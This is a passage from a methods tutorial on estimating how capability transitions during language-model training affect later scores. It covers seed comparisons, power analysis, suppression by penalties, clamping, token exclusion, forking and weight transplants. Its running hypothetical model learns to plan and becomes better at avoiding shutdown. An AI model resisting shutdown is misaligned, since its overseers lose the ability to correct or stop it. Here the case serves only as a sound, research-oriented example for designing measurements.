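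*Selection and parallel trends* (2022) splits the bias of difference-in-differences into two parts. One depends on how units come to be treated, and the other on how outcomes change over time without treatment. For training runs, this suggests asking why some made the transition early, and whether the same cause also predicts how the alignment score changes. Researchers who train their own models can investigate the first question by seeding the weights and the data order separately. If runs with identical initial weights still make the transition at different steps, the initial weights cannot explain the difference, and the researcher can inspect the data order.

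Timing may also be related to the size of the effect. Callaway and Sant'Anna discuss "selective treatment timing", in which the people who benefit most from a programme join it first. Similarly, a run that learns to plan sooner may end up better at planning, and so better at avoiding the off switch. The estimate of −15 would then be correct for A but overstate the effect for a typical run. Reporting early and late runs separately, at the same number of steps after their transitions, helps to reveal such a difference.

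A researcher who finds too little variation in timing between seeds may want to create more by changing the batch size or weight decay, which both affect timing. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to induction heads, doubling the batch size makes the heads form after about 23% fewer steps. But the model has seen about 55% more text by the time they form, and at any given step it has seen twice as much as a model with the original batch size. The two runs therefore no longer have the same continued training, which the comparison is supposed to hold constant. Weight decay has a similar drawback. It greatly reduced the late collapse in Prakash and Martin's digit network, so it could protect an alignment score for reasons unrelated to the transition.

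Comparing runs only with others that share their settings avoids this problem but gives up the extra variation. Using that variation requires assuming that the setting affects alignment only by changing when the transition happens. Researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing alignment scores across settings before any run begins to develop the capability. A difference at that stage shows that the assumption is false, but finding none does not show that it will hold later. Forking runs from a shared checkpoint is a better solution, because the two copies start with the same weights.

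### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Giving each model more test questions is much cheaper than training more models, but it does not address the main source of uncertainty. If σ_run is the standard deviation of the true scores between runs, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation of a single answer around its run's true score, the average over n runs with m prompts each has variance

σ²_run / n + σ²_prompt / (n × m)

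Playing more games per run reduces only the sampling noise, not the variation between runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 10 points and each run plays 200 shutdown games, which adds about 2 points of sampling noise. The total standard deviation is about 10.2 points. With 20,000 games per run, it is still 10.0.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent several weeks interpreting effects smaller than the difference between runs before they measured that difference. They fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and compared training recipes on 1,000 test questions. When they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, and they judged the variation between runs to be about twice the error from sampling questions. This invalidated five conclusions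 they had already written down. Other measures varied far less. The length of the models' reasoning, for example, ranged only from 132 to 152 words across the same three runs, so the number of runs a study needs depends heavily on which score it uses.

For two groups of independent runs, a standard formula for the number in each group is

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the effect that the study should be able to detect. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false positive, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. With σ = 10 points and δ = 8,

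n = 2 × 7.84 × 100 / 64 = 24.5

so the study needs about 25 early runs and 25 late ones. Detecting an effect of 4 points would take about 98 in each group.

Subtracting each run's earlier score can reduce these numbers. If ρ is the correlation between a run's earlier and later scores, the change has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, the variance is 40 instead of 100, and the number of runs needed falls to about 10 per group. If ρ is below 0.5, the subtraction increases the variance.

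Matched pairs save more. If the two runs in each pair have scores that correlate at 0.8, the difference within a pair also has variance 40, and the number of pairs is

n = 7.84 × 40 / 64 = 4.9

or about five. This is too optimistic for so small a sample, because the researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from the same five differences. With five pairs, the proper threshold is 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96, and the study would detect the effect only a little more than half the time. Seven or eight pairs would restore the 80% chance.

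Runs that share a seed are not always highly correlated, and a small number of pairs gives a wide interval even when pairing helps. Hotta and colleagues tested whether reusing a network's layers reduced the loss of grammar from training on captions and images, with three seeds in each of four conditions. Their difference-in-differences estimate was −0.01 points. The 95% interval was −1.44 to 1.41 when all twelve runs were treated as independent, and wider, −1.83 to 1.80, when they were paired by seed. Those intervals imply that pairing reduced the standard error from about 0.62 to 0.42. However, with only three pairs, the noise is estimated so imprecisely that the interval has to extend 4.3 standard errors each way instead of 2.3. Even the narrower interval is compatible with layer reuse having removed more than a third of the loss, so an estimate near zero from three seeds is weak evidence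 of no effect.

A small pilot study also gives a poor estimate of σ. From their three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the true value probably lay anywhere between 2.3 and 27.7. Using their estimate, they calculated that a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 runs per recipe, which was already more than they could run. The same formula gives 3 runs if the standard deviation is 2.3 points and about 400 if it is 27.7.

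Ten public runs per model size is a small sample by these standards. If five runs have made a transition at some step and five have not, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 18 points. Adjusting for earlier scores that correlate at 0.8 with the later ones lowers this to about 11, and the correction for small samples raises both figures. Hull left out analyses with fewer than ten effective clusters (roughly, independent groups) because their estimates and error bars are unreliable.

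Roth and colleagues recommend grouping observations by the unit that independently gets the treatment, which here is the run. A common mistake is to calculate error bars as though every prompt were independent. If A and B each played 1,000 games at every checkpoint, treating the games as independent would put a margin of error of about 4.5 points around the estimate of −15. With a standard deviation of 10 points between runs and a correlation of 0.8 over time, the real margin is about 18 points, so the interval includes zero. The researcher could not calculate that margin from the study's data, because one early run and one late run can't show how much runs differ within each group.

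## Runs in which the transition does not happen

Comparisons between seeds rely on a run happening to make the transition late. Researchers can instead intervene in training to prevent the transition, which is known as suppression. The aim is to produce a matched run, with the same amount and kind of training as the original but without the transition. Its alignment score at step T+k then measures Y(T+k; ∞), which researchers can't measure from any checkpoint of the original run.

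In practice, every method of getting such a run changes something else too:

| Method | What stays equal | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Use a seed that misses the transition by chance | The whole recipe | Initial weights, data order, and perhaps the solution the model learns |
| Give the model too little relevant data, or change the regularization | Architecture and number of steps | What the model learns from, or how large its weights grow |
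| Use an architecture that can't support the capability | Data and schedule | Every other skill that needs the missing part |
| Add a penalty to the training error | Data, architecture and initial weights | What training rewards, and so perhaps what the model learns instead |
| Hold some activations fixed during training | Data, initial weights and training objective | Anything else the fixed parts would have done |
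| Fork the run and skip a training stage | All training before the fork | The total amount of training, and anything else the stage taught |

In grokking experiments, a small enough training set can delay the transition past the end of the run. But over the same number of steps, the network also sees each example more often, which might affect its alignment score. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, changed the data more selectively. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, they estimated how giving it slightly more weight would change each part of the network. If the matrix χ holds these estimates, a small change dh in the weighting of the data changes the network's structure by

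dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change dμ, Wang and Murfet solved for dh using a generalized inverse of χ. In a language model with 3 million parameters, giving less weight to the tokens most closely tied to the induction heads delayed those heads or prevented them from forming, and giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner. They also used reweighting to change how many models learned each of two algorithms that solved a bracket-matching task perfectly on the training data.

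Changing the architecture is the surest way to prevent the transition. As Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) point out in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, a one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. But a one-layer model also lacks everything else a second layer would have learned, so it is a poor match for a two-layer model on almost any alignment score.

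### Penalizing attention to grammar

The founding example of suppression by penalty is the BERT study by Chen and colleagues. BERT's attention heads link grammatical neighbours shortly before its grammar improves, which suggested that the grammar depended on the links. But a comparison of 25 public BERT runs gave no support. Runs whose attention followed grammar more closely did not score higher on the grammar test. To settle the question, Chen and colleagues trained BERT with this loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

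L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σ_i Σ_{x_j ∈ D(x_i)} γ(x_i, x_j)

L_MLM is BERT's usual error at filling in hidden words in the text x. D(x_i) is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word x_i, as "red" depends on "car" in "red car". An automatic parser supplied these pairs. The score γ measures how strongly the network links two words. It is the sum of the largest attention weight that any head places from x_i to x_j and the largest from x_j to x_i. The loss penalizes these links when λ is positive and rewards them when λ is negative.

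Chen and colleagues trained three seeds for each setting. After 100,000 steps, the averages were:

| Training | Error on hidden words | Grammar test | General language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

With the penalty on throughout training, neither the spike in grammatical attention nor the later jump in grammar scores clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for the grammatical gains. But the grammar result is modest, because the penalized models still scored well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, and the gap of 0.07 is only about twice its standard error.

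The rewarded runs suggest that interfering with attention itself harms performance. They matched ordinary runs on grammar but were much worse at filling in hidden words and at general language tasks. Some of the penalized runs' poor performance on those two measures may therefore have come from the interference rather than the missing structure.

### The rival strategy

The penalized models also learned something else in place of the grammatical links. Their error began to fall steeply at about step 6,000, while the big drop in ordinary runs came between steps 20,000 and 30,000. For a while, the penalized models were ahead. Chen and colleagues call this an alternative strategy and think it relies more on the general content of a passage than on the words closest to the gap. At about the same step, the models began to get better at predicting a hidden word from a long stretch of surrounding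 text, and only later improved with shorter stretches. Their attention also depended less on how near a word was.

This raised the possibility that learning grammatical links early was getting in the way of something useful. Chen and colleagues tested this by starting with the penalty on (λ = 0.001) and setting λ to zero partway through. The result depended on when they did so:

- When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, before the rival strategy appeared, the grammatical links formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. The error at step 100,000 was slightly lower, at 1.75 instead of 1.77.
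- When they lifted it while the rival strategy was forming, the models were the worst on every measure.
- When they lifted it later, the spike in grammatical attention never came, but the damage to the models' performance was limited.

Runs with a longer penalty had less time to recover by step 100,000. But recovery time does not explain the pattern, which was much the same when Chen and colleagues tested every model exactly 50,000 steps after lifting its penalty. The evidence that brief suppression helps is weaker. Chen and colleagues picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest error among the release times they tried, which tends to exaggerate an advantage, and the advantage had disappeared by step 300,000.

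For a capability-jump study, the rival strategy is the more serious problem. Suppose a penalty stops the hypothetical model from learning to plan, and it instead learns to imitate the players in its training games, who usually accept shutdown. Its shutdown score will stay high partly because it can't plan and partly because it imitates, so the difference between its score and the original run's will include the effect of imitation. A steep fall in training error that occurs in the suppressed run but not in the original is a warning sign of a rival strategy.

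A researcher might lift a penalty to make the transition happen late and then look for a change in alignment. The timed runs also show that lifting the penalty while the model is learning something else can damage the model, whether or not the delayed transition occurs.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected some factor entangled with grammatical attention. They argue that it targeted a narrow feature, and that the grammar gains always came after the attention structure, even when they made that structure form at a different time. This is good evidence that grammar depends on the attention structure or something close to it, but it doesn't make the penalized run a clean baseline for other scores.

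### Withholding the reward for copying

Researchers can also stop rewarding a capability without penalizing it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues did this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) to test a claim about induction heads. Language models get better at using their prompts when these heads form, and Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that this transition gives rise to a wide range of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

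Şahin and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on ordinary text. For one model, they excluded from the training loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying, because that token and the one before it had appeared as a pair earlier in the text. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total, and the model still read them. The usual sudden rise of induction heads did not occur in this model.

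Because this model learned from fewer predictions, its poor copying might have come simply from having less to learn from. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a sham control, a run that gets a similar intervention aimed at something irrelevant. It ignored equally many tokens, chosen at random. At step 5,000, the models' accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was:

| Training | Copying accuracy |
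|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7% |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% |
| Copyable tokens ignored | 13.3% |

The number of ignored tokens therefore made almost no difference to copying. What mattered was which tokens they were.

The model trained without copyable tokens still learned tasks from examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Across 34 such tasks, this model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. On prompts whose examples didn't contain the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same stage of training. The link between copying and learning from examples was therefore at least much weaker than researchers had inferred from seeing the two emerge together.

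But suppression was incomplete. By the end of training, the model's copying accuracy had recovered to roughly a third of the ordinary model's, and one of its 128 attention heads still matched repeated text strongly, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The main results come from one seed, though two more seeds trained on different hardware showed similar trends. The sham run stopped at step 5,000, about a quarter of the way through training.

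The method also has a side effect that the sham control can't reveal. Once copyable tokens no longer count, repeating what followed last time is always wrong on the tokens that remain, so training discourages copying instead of merely failing to teach it. The model's accuracy at repeating passages of natural text fell over time, and six of its ten strongest matching heads made the correct token less likely. A model that has learned to avoid a behaviour may differ in other ways from one that never learned it.

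### Clamping activations

A penalty discourages an internal pattern, but the network may learn to get around the penalty. Clamping sets the pattern directly. At every training step, the researcher overwrites chosen activations (the numbers passing through the network) with fixed or computed values and trains the rest of the network with those values in place.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used clamping to find out why induction heads form so suddenly. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences containing two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The network had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could find the answer only in the sequence itself. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right half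 the time, but then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

Three parts have to work together to solve this task. One passes information about each character to the label after it, another finds the earlier character that matches the last one, and a third copies the matching label to the output. Singh and colleagues supplied perfect versions of two parts by clamping and let the network learn only the remaining one. The error then fell smoothly from the start, without the long plateau.

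A simple model shows why. Suppose three sets of numbers a, b and c have to reach target values a*, b* and c*, and the error depends on their product:

L = ½ Σ_{i,j,k} (a*_i b*_j c*_k − a_i b_j c_k)²

The training signal for a is proportional to both b and c. If all three start near zero, none of them gets much signal, and the error hardly changes. Once they have grown a little, each strengthens the signal to the others, and the error drops quickly. With b and c clamped to their targets, a gets a strong signal immediately.

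### Why checkpoints give only correlational evidence

Singh and colleagues also used this model to argue that analysing checkpoints can't replace intervening in training. A researcher could take each checkpoint of an ordinary run, set b and c to their final values, and measure the error that remains because of a. This intervention on the checkpoint correctly shows how far a has developed, but the resulting curve still drops suddenly because a learned alongside immature versions of b and c. Clamping b and c throughout training shows that a doesn't develop abruptly by nature, although anyone looking only at the checkpoint curve would conclude that it does.

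In the transformer, too, the copying part seemed to emerge in a sudden transition when Singh and colleagues perfected the matching part at each saved checkpoint, but it developed smoothly when they clamped the matching part during training. Changing a checkpoint shows what a part contributes to the model's behaviour at that step, but not how the part's development affected what the rest of the network learned. In a capability-jump study, switching off the planning mechanism at step 50,000 likewise shows whether the model currently needs it to resist shutdown, but not whether the model would have learned to resist if the mechanism had never formed.

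Most of Singh's clamps supplied a finished part, which makes a transition happen earlier. To obtain a matched run, a researcher would instead clamp a necessary part to a useless value, such as zero. Singh and colleagues tried something close to this when they switched off seven of the eight heads in the second layer throughout training. The network still learned the task whichever head they left on, but it learned later. Blocking the head that normally performs the task may therefore delay the transition without preventing it, because another head can take its place.

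Clamps have side effects too. Singh and colleagues found that forcing a single first-layer head to attend to the previous token changed little, but forcing all eight severely slowed learning, probably because some of them normally help with copying. The effect of freezing weights from a finished network depended on the seed. First-layer weights from a run with the same seed greatly sped up learning in the second layer, but weights from runs with other seeds helped much less. Each run stores the same information in different places, so a second layer with different initial weights has to learn where to find it.

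An ordinary run in this study took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. Clamping a large language model would be far harder, and it requires knowing which activations to clamp. Researchers know this for induction heads but not for anything like planning.

### Skipping a training stage

Sometimes a capability comes from a distinct stage of training, such as fine-tuning on a particular dataset. A researcher can then fork the run, starting a second run from the checkpoint just before that stage and leaving the stage out. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage S on a model that trains for K steps as

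τ = Y_K(1_S) − Y_K(0_S)

Here Y_K(1_S) is the final model's score with the stage included, and Y_K(0_S) is its score with the stage left out.

Suppose a model trains on general text up to step 40,000, then on planning problems up to step 45,000, then on conversations up to step 60,000. A researcher can remove the planning stage by loading the checkpoint from step 40,000 and starting the conversation stage from there.

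The researcher also has to decide how to handle the optimizer's state and the learning rate. Most optimizers keep a running average of recent updates, called momentum, and the average after the planning problems would differ from the one saved at step 40,000. If a single learning rate schedule covers the whole run, the researcher can continue it from step 40,000, which gives the conversation stage higher learning rates than it originally had, or skip ahead to step 45,000, which gives it the same ones.

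When Zhang and colleagues removed a whole stage, they reset both the optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule at the start of the next stage. When they removed only a few steps within a stage, they let the schedule advance as if those steps had happened but left the momentum unchanged. Either convention is reasonable as long as the original run follows it too. If the optimizer state resets only in the fork, the comparison includes the effect of the reset.

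A fork that skips the 5,000 steps of planning problems finishes after 55,000 steps of training instead of 60,000, so any difference could come from the shorter training. A better fork replaces those steps with 5,000 steps of something similar that doesn't teach planning, such as descriptions of the same games with the moves in random order. The researcher also has to check that the model doesn't learn to plan later from the conversations.

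The main aim of Zhang and colleagues was to estimate a stage's effect without retraining. Their method records the original run and calculates approximately how the removal of each update would have carried through to the final weights. They prove that the error of this estimate is at most

(C D² / 2) e^{2ηΛ(K − s)}

where D is the total size of the changes that the stage's steps made, η is the highest learning rate, Λ measures how strongly training amplifies small differences, s is the step at which the stage began, and C is a constant. The limit grows exponentially with the number of steps after s, so early stages are the hardest to assess.

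In tests on photographs of celebrities, the estimates correlated with real retraining at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for the first, second and third stages. On chest X-rays, however, the third stage had the lowest correlation, 0.74. The method is probably poorly suited to sudden transitions because it assumes that removing an update has a small, roughly proportional effect. The method may help researchers choose which stages to investigate, but a capability-jump study should retrain the model.

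### Adding the capability without the training

A matched run trains a model for longer without the transition. In the opposite control, the researcher adds the later capability to an early checkpoint by copying in the relevant weights from a later one. If the alignment score changes at once, continued training of the rest of the network can't be the cause.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) carried out such a transplant in *Copying Before Suppression*. They studied sentences that mention two people, repeat one of the names and break off where the other belongs. For example, the next word after "Mary and John went to a shop, and John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Early in training, the public Pythia models prefer the repeated name, in this case "John". At step 2,000, the 160-million-weight model preferred the right name in only 31.7% of cases, which is worse than guessing, but it later became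 almost perfect.

In the finished model, much of the reduction in the repeated name's probability comes from one attention head. This head placed less than 1% of its attention on the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% by step 3,000. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the same position in the early checkpoint and left the other weights unchanged, accuracy rose to 68.7%.

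They also measured the strength of the preference, taking the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the repeated one. This difference was −0.753 in the early model, 0.849 after the transplant and 3.790 in the finished model, so the transplant closed

(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) = 35.3%

of the gap. In models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, it closed 67.9% and 40.5%.

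Copying any trained weights into an early model might have helped, so Dahiya and Blondin also tried a sham transplant of eight other heads, chosen at random from those not known to promote the right name. The sham closed much less of the gap: −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% in the three models. Eight heads are not an exact match for one, but moving more weights should, if anything, have favoured the sham. In a separate test, they inserted the finished head's output instead of its weights, and compared it with the output of another head of similar size. In the model with 160 million weights, the finished head's output improved the difference by 0.583 and the other head's by only 0.013. Multiplying the immature head's own output by up to sixteen never brought accuracy above 36.3%, so the head was not simply producing the right output too weakly.

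A capability-jump study could use the same procedure with an alignment score. Suppose a researcher moves the planning mechanism from step 44,000 into the checkpoint from step 40,000, and shutdown acceptance falls from 95% to 65%. The mechanism would then be enough to cause most of the drop without further training. If acceptance stays at 95%, later learning or drift may explain the drop instead. But the transplant may also have failed to produce working planning, so the researcher has to measure planning again afterwards.

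To test whether the capability changes later learning, the researcher could train two copies of the early checkpoint further on the same data, one with the transplant and one with a sham transplant. If acceptance falls only in the copy that can plan, and only after more training, then planning has changed what the model learns.

A transplanted mature head relies on other parts of the network that are still immature at the early checkpoint, which helps explain why a single head closed only part of the gap. In the model with 410 million weights, adding eight heads that promote the right name raised the figure from 67.9% to 88.1%. The transplanted weights also came from step 143,000, so they carry the effects of much more training than weights from just after the transition would. The two checkpoints should come from the same run, because each seed stores information in different places, as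 Singh found by freezing weights.

### Checking a matched run

Before using a suppressed run as a baseline, the researcher needs to show that the capability is absent. One test at one checkpoint isn't enough. Copying partly returned in Şahin's model after step 5,000, and Singh's networks learned their task late when they had only one head. Testing should therefore continue until the last step at which the study compares alignment scores. It should include easier versions of the task and a search for the internal mechanism, since a model may have part of a capability that it can't yet use. If the suppressed run has some of the capability, the comparison shows the effect of having more of it rather than of having it at all.

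The two runs should also process the same tokens in the same order, with the same starting weights and the same batch size and learning rate at every step. A model may not learn from every token it processes, as the ignored tokens in Şahin's experiment illustrate, so the researcher should also report how many predictions counted towards training. Comparing the runs on skills unrelated to the capability also helps. Chen's penalized models, for example, were much worse at filling in hidden words. If the suppressed model is much worse at everything, its alignment score may differ for that reason alone.

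A sham penalty of equal strength helps to measure such side effects. In Chen's experiment, it could penalize attention between random pairs of words that are as far apart as the grammatical pairs. The sham can be adjusted until its average contribution to each weight update is about as large as that of the real penalty. This is better than using the same λ, which wouldn't make the two penalties equally strong because one may be much easier for a network to avoid.

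Suppose that at step 42,000 the invented model accepts shutdown in 60% of games after ordinary training, 85% with the real penalty and 66% with the sham, under which it still learns to plan. If both penalties have the same side effect P, then

real penalty = Y(42,000; ∞) + P = 85

sham penalty = Y(42,000; T) + P = 66

Subtracting the first line from the second gives an effect of 66 − 85 = −19 points. Comparing the ordinary run with the suppressed one would have given −25, because the penalty itself raised acceptance by 6 points. The sham penalty corrects only for side effects that both penalties share, so it can't correct for an alternative strategy that the model learns only when it can't learn the original one.

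Preventing the transition in two different ways helps separate the effect of its absence from the side effects of each intervention. Induction heads are well suited to this test because researchers have already suppressed them by reweighting tokens, by ignoring the error on copyable tokens and, in Aoyama and Wilcox's work, by penalizing attention. Ignoring copyable tokens teaches a model to avoid copying, while an attention penalty leaves copying useful but penalizes one way of doing it. If both gave an effect of about −19 points, side effects would be an unlikely explanation, since two different interventions would have to produce the same error. If one gave −19 and the other −3, the researcher would need to find out what each model had learned instead.

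## A study that combines the controls: language models and human reading times

Aoyama and Wilcox combined several of these controls in one study of how well a language model's word predictions match the time people take to read each word. Their score for this match rises early in training and falls after a transition, and they tried to find out whether the transition causes the fall. The score does not measure whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend, but researchers would face the same problem if an alignment score fell after a capability jump.

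### How the score works

People tend to read a word faster when it is easy to predict. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, which researchers convert into a number called surprisal:

surprisal(w_i) = −log P(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1})

With natural logarithms, a word's surprisal is about 0.7 if its probability is 50% and about 4.6 if its probability is 1%.

Aoyama and Wilcox fitted two linear regressions to people's reading times. The baseline regression used only the length and frequency of each word and of the few words before it. The full regression also used the model's surprisal for those words. The score is the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a regression fits its data:

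ΔLL = LL(baseline + surprisal) − LL(baseline)

They calculated ΔLL at successive checkpoints on four sets of reading data. Three (Dundee, Provo and MECO) record eye movements. The fourth, Natural Stories, records how long people spent on each word while reading at their own pace.

### The two-billion-token hypothesis

Oh and Schuler (2023) had already reported the decline in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*. They tested eight of the public Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Most matched reading times best at step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of text, then got steadily worse at this while still improving at predicting text. By the end of training, larger models matched reading times less well than smaller ones.

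This result may mean that the decline begins at about 2 billion tokens regardless of what else happens in the run, possibly because models become better than people at predicting rare words. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found that learning to predict rare words improved the match to reading times until step 1,000, after which the errors on those words' reading times began to grow. If this fully explains the decline, then the decline is drift from continued training and would happen without any transition.

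Comparing the Pythia models can't show whether the peak depends on the token count or on the formation of induction heads, because the two coincide in every model. All the models processed the same text in the same order, in batches of about 2.1 million tokens, and their induction heads form between 1 and 2 billion tokens. The timing of the peak is also imprecise. The neighbouring public checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the true peak could be anywhere between about 1 and 4 billion tokens.

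Aoyama and Wilcox proposed that the decline begins at the transition, which they defined by the appearance of induction heads and of attention heads that link grammatically related words. To distinguish this from the two-billion-token hypothesis, they needed models that make the transition at a different token count.

### Experiment 1: moving the transition

They got such models by changing the batch size. They trained small two-layer GPT-2-style models with batches of 4, 16 and 64 text sequences, and compared them with three Pythia models. According to the formula that Aoyama and colleagues later fitted, induction heads take about 5.7 times as many tokens (16^0.63) to form with batches of 64 as with batches of 4. With batches of 4, the transition came at around 64 million tokens, long before 2 billion.

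For each model, Aoyama and Wilcox dated the transition by the first checkpoint at which a measure of the new heads passed a threshold. Across the six models, the correlations between the transition and the peak in ΔLL were:

| Reading data | Grammatical heads | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Provo | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Natural Stories | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MECO | −0.07 | 0.15 |

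On three of the four datasets, the peak moved with the transition, which is strong evidence against the peak occurring at a fixed count of 2 billion tokens. Transition times ranged from 64 million to 2 billion tokens, according to the follow-up paper, a factor of about 30. Aoyama and Wilcox describe the pattern as holding across three orders of magnitude, but that is the span of their plot's axes.

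The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the three Pythia models all make the transition at about the same point, far later than the small models. The correlation on a logarithmic scale would still be 0.90 if the small models made the transition at 32, 64 and 128 million tokens but peaked in the reverse order, at 128, 64 and 32 million, while all three Pythia models had both events at 2,048 million. Only three models differ in batch size alone, and each of their early checkpoints is at double the token count of the one before, so a transition and a peak at the same checkpoint could be almost a factor of two apart, in either order.

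MECO is weak evidence in either direction, because with six models a correlation of 0.15 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.75 to 0.86. Aoyama and Wilcox note that other researchers had found errors in MECO, such as misaligned words, but their own analysis used a corrected version, so those errors may not explain the result.

### What else batch size changes

Batch size is a confounder here because it affects the rest of training as well as the transition. In the follow-up paper, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 also lowered the models' final error on new text, and raising it further increased the error again. The peak may therefore have moved because the whole course of learning shifted, and the appearance of the new heads was only one part of that shift.

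Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, suggest a different milestone, the point in training when a model's predictions most resemble those from simple counts of word sequences. In the Pythia models, the match to reading times nearly always peaked at this point. They argue that people's eyes move on too quickly for them to use a full understanding of the preceding text, so reading times mostly reflect simple statistics such as how often one word follows another. Language models learn these statistics early, before more complex patterns.

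The two explanations are compatible, since the new heads may let a model move beyond simple statistics. But if Michaelov and Levy are right, a model that moved beyond simple statistics gradually, without a transition, should also show a decline.

Aoyama and Wilcox also trained a model with no attention layers, and its score did not fall when the scores of the one- and two-layer models began to. They take this as further support for their hypothesis. However, a model without attention can't use any word before the current one, so it never gets past word-pair statistics, and Michaelov and Levy's account predicts the same result. The one-layer model is more informative because its score also peaked and fell even though it can't form induction heads, which shows that induction heads are not necessary for a decline.

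Oh and Schuler's smallest models don't fit either original hypothesis well. Some two-layer models peaked at around step 2,000 instead of 1,000, on the same data and with the same batch size, and then levelled off. If the peak came at a fixed token count, these models would also have peaked at around step 1,000. The transition doesn't explain the later peak either if model size has no significant effect on when induction heads form, as Aoyama and colleagues found, although they did not test models that small.

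### Experiment 2: removing heads one at a time

If the new heads directly make a model's predictions less humanlike, removing them from a trained model should raise ΔLL. Aoyama and Wilcox removed each attention head in turn, left the attention of the other heads unchanged, and recorded how much ΔLL rose or fell. They then tested whether removing the heads that most strongly followed grammar or matched repeated text raised ΔLL most. They computed 200 correlations, one for each combination of five models, five checkpoints, four datasets and two measures of the heads.

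The correlations tended to have opposite signs in the small models and the Pythia models, and more than half of the model checkpoints showed no significant correlation. Aoyama and Wilcox report that none of the 200 correlations remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests and so requires a p-value below 0.00025. They conclude that specific heads can't account for the decline.

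Their published numbers contradict the claim about significance. On the Dundee data at 2 billion tokens, the correlation for induction heads was 0.70 across the 48 heads of the smallest Pythia model, which gives a p-value below one in a million by the standard test. The correlations in the two larger models, 0.61 across 144 heads and 0.43 across 384 heads, are also clearly significant. A few extreme heads may account for these results, and on the other three datasets the corresponding correlations were only −0.11 to 0.16. So there is some evidence that induction heads directly lower the score, but it comes from one dataset.

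The test had little chance of detecting a correlation in the small models. With 16 heads, the correlation must be about 0.8 to pass the corrected threshold, and with 8 heads it must be about 0.95. Removing heads one at a time can also miss an effect that several heads share.

### Experiment 3: suppressing the transition

Aoyama and Wilcox then tested whether the transition changes what a model learns afterwards. They trained five two-layer models on 10 billion tokens each, with a batch size of 4. They trained one normally, two with the syntactic penalty that Chen and colleagues devised for BERT, and two with a penalty on copying. For each penalty, one model used a strength of λ = 0.001 and the other used 0.01.

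For the copying penalty, they generated random sequences of 50 to 512 tokens and repeated each one to fill the model's input. At every training step, they penalized attention from each token to the token that had followed it in the previous repetition, the attention pattern that induction heads use to copy.

Both penalties worked as intended. The stronger syntactic penalty kept grammatical attention low throughout, while the weaker one let it rise briefly before fading. Grammar scores were also lower. The copying penalty kept induction heads from forming and made the models worse at using earlier text.

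The effects on ΔLL were mixed:

- **Syntactic penalty.** The penalized models generally finished with higher scores than the normal model. The clearest case was Natural Stories, where the normal model's score fell after the transition, the score with the weaker penalty levelled off, and the score with the stronger penalty kept rising.
- **Copying penalty.** It helped in some cases, but the weaker penalty lowered the final score on Natural Stories, and both strengths lowered it on MECO.

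On Dundee, the models with the syntactic penalty scored lower than the normal model around the transition, then declined less and finished higher. Their smaller decline is hard to interpret because it began from a lower peak. Many of these models still declined somewhat.

Aoyama and Wilcox suggest that incomplete suppression may explain the remaining decline, which is plausible because each penalty targeted only one of the two kinds of head. They report grammatical attention only for the models with the syntactic penalty, and induction heads only for those with the copying penalty, so a model could still have developed the kind of head its penalty did not target. But drift would also produce a decline that survives suppression. A model with both penalties would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

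### Whether the penalty alone could explain the gain

A model that predicts text less well can match human reading times better. Oh and Schuler found that models of different sizes fell along a single curve relating prediction error to ΔLL, and past the curve's peak, models with lower error matched reading times less well. Any penalty that impairs a model could therefore improve its final match to reading times, even if the penalty had nothing to do with grammar or copying. Chen's penalty did impair BERT. Aoyama and Wilcox don't report the prediction error of their penalized models, and they had no sham penalty for comparison.

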